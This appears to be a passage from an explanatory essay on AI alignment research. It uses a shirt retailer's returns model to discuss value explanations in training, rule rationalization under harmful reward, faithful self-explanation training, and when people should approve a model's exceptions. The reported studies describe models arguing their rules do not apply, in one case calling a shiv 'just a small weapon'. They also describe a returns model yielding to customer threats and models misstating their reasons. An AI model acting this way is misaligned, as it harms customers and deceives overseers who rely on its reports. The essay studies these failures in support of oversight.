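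Kutasov and colleagues summarize this as the reasons mattering more than the actions. There is good evidence that the text around an action affects what a model learns from it. The evidence that the reasons themselves caused the effect is weaker, because rewriting an answer can improve its advice as well as its reasoning. The experiments also provide little evidence about faithfulness. The researchers use "reasoning" to mean the explanation that the assistant gives the user. They measured how often the trained models misbehaved, but did not test whether the explanations matched the causes of the models' behavior. They did find that a trained model described its own beliefs differently depending on whether they asked what "Claude" thinks or what "you" think, and this gap persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5.

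They found that training on dilemmas that resembled the tests reduced misbehavior on the tests but not on other measures, which made the tests less informative. If the shirt company trains its model on the 600 audit requests, the model may pass the next audit and still give in to threats worded differently. The company should write new requests for training and leave out the ones from the audit.

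Li and colleagues (2026) found a similar benefit from explaining values, according to *It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026). In work on a method called model spec midtraining, they compared a bare list of rules with one that explained the values behind the same rules. The explanations made models less likely to commit "policy misuse", in which a model reinterprets its own rules to justify breaking them. A returns model would be doing this if it read "original condition" generously only when a customer made threats.

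Khursheed and colleagues' own experiment went the other way. They trained gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, to follow a constitution with five rules: avoid harm, be honest, never game an evaluation, favor America and prefer six listed cheeses. They included the cheeses because the original model had no such preference, so it was easy to see whether the training had worked. One version of the constitution gave no reason for the rules, a second said they applied because the constitution assigned them, and a third kept the rule to favor America and derived the other four from America's interests. For example, it told the model to avoid harm because America's lead in AI depended on the world trusting American AI.

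After training, the models nearly always chose the listed cheeses and American companies, which the original model rarely did. When asked why, the model with assigned rules cited its constitution, and the model with value-based rules cited benefits to America. The two models made much the same choices, but each gave the reason it had learned to give. This result doesn't show that either reason produced the choices.

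Next the researchers used reinforcement learning to reward the models for breaking the rule against harm, but only when a harmful request was disguised as a math problem. After 60 steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82% of such requests and the models trained on a constitution to 60%. After 120 steps the difference had almost disappeared. When the researchers kept rewarding obedience to the constitution on some of the other prompts, the rate of harmful answers still reached 65%.

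The models trained on a constitution argued that their rules did not apply before giving 92% of their harmful answers. One reasoned that a shiv, an improvised knife, was "just a small weapon". The comparison model, which received the same rewards for harmful answers but never learned the constitution, argued this way before 34% of its harmful answers. Otherwise, it often treated the request as an ordinary optimization problem. The constitution-trained models had therefore retained their rules, and learning them seems to have made the models more likely to argue that the rules did not apply. Howe and Carroll found the same pattern when the rules were only in the prompt.

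The reason behind the rules made little difference to how often the three versions argued their way out of them, or to the terms they used. When asked how to use stolen credit card details, the model with assigned rules noted that there would be no physical harm, and the one with bare rules noted that the crime was not violent.

These results are compatible with those of Kutasov and colleagues, who say they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to cheat when training rewards cheating. Khursheed and colleagues also tested a single small model, trained it once on each constitution and used rewards that they call very contrived. And a rule against harm that rests on a country's reputation is not the best example of explaining values. That reason resembles the motive of Kant's grocer, and a model given a better one might have followed the rule for longer.

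For the returns desk, though, if the shirt model learned to give in because its training rewarded it for calming angry customers, it seems clear that the company should change that reward before adding a page on why the returns policy exists. Otherwise, the model may still give in to threats and only argue more skillfully that the policy allows it. Its arguments were visible in the chain of thought, so a monitor could have looked for a model that kept explaining why its rules did not apply.

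### Training a model to report what moved it

None of these methods trains a model's stated reason to match the reason it acted on. Doi, Isonuma and Yanaka (2025) tried this on a small scale in *Investigating Training and Generalization in Faithful Self-Explanations of Large Language Models*, using two now-old models built on Meta's Llama 2 and simple tasks such as deciding whether a short message is positive or negative.

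Nobody can look up a model's true reason, so the researchers estimated it from the model's behavior. For each message, they hid one word at a time and measured how much less probable the model's original answer became. For a word *w* in a message *x*, the influence is

I(*w*) = p(answer given *x*) − p(answer given *x* without *w*)

In "I hate waking up early", hiding "hate" would probably affect the model's answer most. They then trained the model to name its most influential word when asked which word had decided its answer. They tested this on new messages by hiding the word it named and counting how often its answer changed.

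In the larger model's judgments of positive and negative messages, the share of explanations that passed this test rose from 14.0% to 25.5%. Even the words the researchers had picked for the training examples passed only about 30% of the time, because hiding one word often doesn't change the answer. The training also helped somewhat on two tasks the model had not practiced. A model that had learned to name its most important word got better at rewriting a message to flip its own answer.

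For comparison, the researchers trained the same model on correct answers only. Its accuracy rose from 71% to 90%, while the share of its explanations that passed went from 14.0% to 14.1%. This is the clearest evidence in these studies that rewarding good decisions does not by itself produce faithful reasons. In a few of the other combinations of model, task and type of explanation, even training on explanations left the score unchanged or lowered it. The researchers worked almost entirely with one-word explanations of simple classifications, so we can't assume the method would work for a paragraph about a returns policy.

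The shirt company could imitate the method, since its audit has already shown which facts change the model's decisions. It would train the model to write, when it accepts a request like the original one, that it did so because of the threat. The model would still act on a bad reason, but it would admit it. A reviewer who read such an admission would have caught the problem on the first day, without sending 600 requests.

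The company would also have to repeat the work after any training that changed the model's decisions, because a sentence that was faithful to the old model could be false of the new one. So it makes sense to fix the decisions first, run the audit again, and then train the model to report the new findings.

### How much to leave to the model

Customers keep writing in while this goes on. The company can let the model keep making exceptions and check a sample afterwards. It can let the model make exceptions only in certain cases, such as those with a photo from the week of delivery. Or it can have the model recommend exceptions and a person decide.

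The choice depends partly on what a mistake costs compared with a check. Suppose a person can check a request for $4 and is always right, and a wrong decision costs the company or the customer the price of the shirt. Checking every request is worthwhile if the model's error rate times the price is more than $4. With the past mix of customers, the model was wrong about 11.6% of the time, so checking is worthwhile for shirts that cost more than about $35 (4/0.116). With the new mix, it would be wrong about 48% of the time, and checking would be worthwhile for shirts that cost more than about $8.

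Requiring approval only for exceptions would save money on checks. But for every 100 requests from the new customers, it would stop about 22 wrong refunds and miss about 26 wrong refusals. Giving refused customers an easy way to reach a person would help, though some will give up before using it.

It also matters whether the company can undo a mistake. It can pay a wrongly refused customer next week and apologize. DiSorbo and colleagues also asked people about a family whose income is a dollar above the limit for immediate food stamps and who might otherwise wait up to 45 days for benefits, and 79.1% would have provided the food stamps. A later correction would not feed the family in the meantime, so someone should review such a refusal the same day. Sometimes waiting for approval causes the harm. When a person has fainted on the sidewalk beyond a red light and the road is empty, 83.3% would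 drive through, and a system that had to ask first would be useless there.

Finally, someone has to be able to check whether an exception was right. A delivery photo makes this easy for torn shirts. It is much harder when a loan officer overlooks a low credit score because the applicant's finances are expected to recover, since the bank may not find out for years whether they did. Where no one can check the exceptions, even a long record of them is little evidence that the model can be trusted, and the company has to rely mainly on the model's stated reasons. Those are weak evidence if the model is known to misstate them.

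If the company does require approval, it would be sensible to use the instructions that worked best for Kutasov and colleagues. These had the model state its disagreement with an unjust rule openly and argue for changing it, but leave the decision to people. A returns model with these instructions would write that the policy's wording excludes the torn shirt, that the shirt arrived torn, and that it recommends accepting the return. It could also list anything else in the message that might have swayed it, such as the threat. This adds only a line, and the model doesn't have to claim to know its own motives. The approver should still look at the photo before reading the recommendation.

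Some exceptions should be written into the rule. If torn shirts arrive every week, the company can change "original condition" to "the condition in which it arrived". The model would then need no discretion to accept their return, and a customer could point to the rule if the model refused her. The company would still have to test the model under the new wording, since a model that gives in to threats may also break a clear rule.

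### One torn shirt and four thousand

For $30 shirts and the past mix of customers, the calculation slightly favors leaving the model alone, because checks become worthwhile only at $35. That margin is too thin to rely on, and the threshold will fall far below $30 if word spreads that threats work. The calculation also counts polite customers' losses as an ordinary cost, although these customers have a fair complaint about unequal treatment.

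A reasonable company would leave the original refund in place, correct the file and reword the policy. It would let the model accept returns by itself when a photo from the week of delivery shows the damage, and have a person handle all other returns and any objection to a refusal. It would also review a sample of the model's decisions each month and count how many customers make threats. If that number rose sharply, the company would withdraw the model's discretion until it had repeated the audit.

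Suppose that a department store asks to return 4,000 of the same shirts at a wholesale price of $20 each, says that they arrived torn, and adds that it will drop the brand if the company refuses. The policy, the claim and the threat are much the same, but $80,000 is at stake. Even at the model's old error rate of 11.6%, letting it decide would mean an expected loss of over $9,000, while having an employee open a sample of the boxes would cost a few hundred dollars. The error rate would probably be higher here, since the old one comes from single shirts and individual customers. The store might also destroy the shirts once it has its money, and the company might run out of time to claim against the courier.

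Here the model should collect the delivery records and leave the decision to a person, even if it has decided well on single shirts. If it has already paid, the company should inspect the shirts before deciding whether to reverse any of the payment. If 600 arrived torn and the rest were fine, the store would keep $12,000, whatever the model's reason for paying. The company would ask for the other $68,000 back, though it probably wouldn't have done so for a single shirt.
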